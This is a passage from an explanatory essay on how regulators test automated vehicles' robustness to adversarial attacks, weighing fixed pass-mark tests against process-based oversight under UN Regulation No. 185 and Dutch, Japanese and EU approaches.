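The main argument for compulsory robustness tests is that a manufacturer free to choose its own attack can choose a weak one, perhaps without realising it. For example, when Boloor and colleagues searched for painted lines that would mislead a driving system, a poorly chosen objective made the system look much safer than it was. A common test would at least make vehicles comparable. Regulation No. 185 relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of the regulation's requirements had no specific provisions for assessment.

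The opposing view is that a fixed test soon measures only how well manufacturers have prepared for it. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's processes, from data collection to monitoring, instead of through technical requirements. The proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to avoid special AI tests for each product. There is evidence for the concern about fixed tests. The driving agent that Wei and colleagues trained to resist attacks crashed far more often when the budget was slightly larger, so a test at the smaller budget would have made the agent look safer than it was. The same budget would also mean different things for a policy that takes pixels as input and one that takes distances. And if regulators had used the published sign patterns as their test, most of the commercial cars would have passed, even if they were vulnerable to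 a pattern designed for them.

These objections are strong against a test that uses a fixed set of patterns or a single perturbation budget. They are weaker if the test specifies the required outcome, such as stopping for the pedestrian, and the attacker's access and resources, but lets independent testers choose attacks that the manufacturer has not seen. Such a test would be more expensive and harder to repeat exactly. It would not prove that the car is safe against every attack, but it would limit a manufacturer's ability to choose a convenient one.

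The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already use both approaches, combining performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own evidence of safety. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and their failures are hard to reproduce.

The dispute also affects how quickly a manufacturer can fix a weakness. A paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs validation and assessment again. The Dutch proposal is meant to avoid re-approval when a model changes. Faster updates would help after someone discovers an attack pattern that works. But retraining against one attack can make a policy worse at ordinary driving or leave it open to another attack, so the updated car also needs testing in ordinary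 driving and against other attacks.
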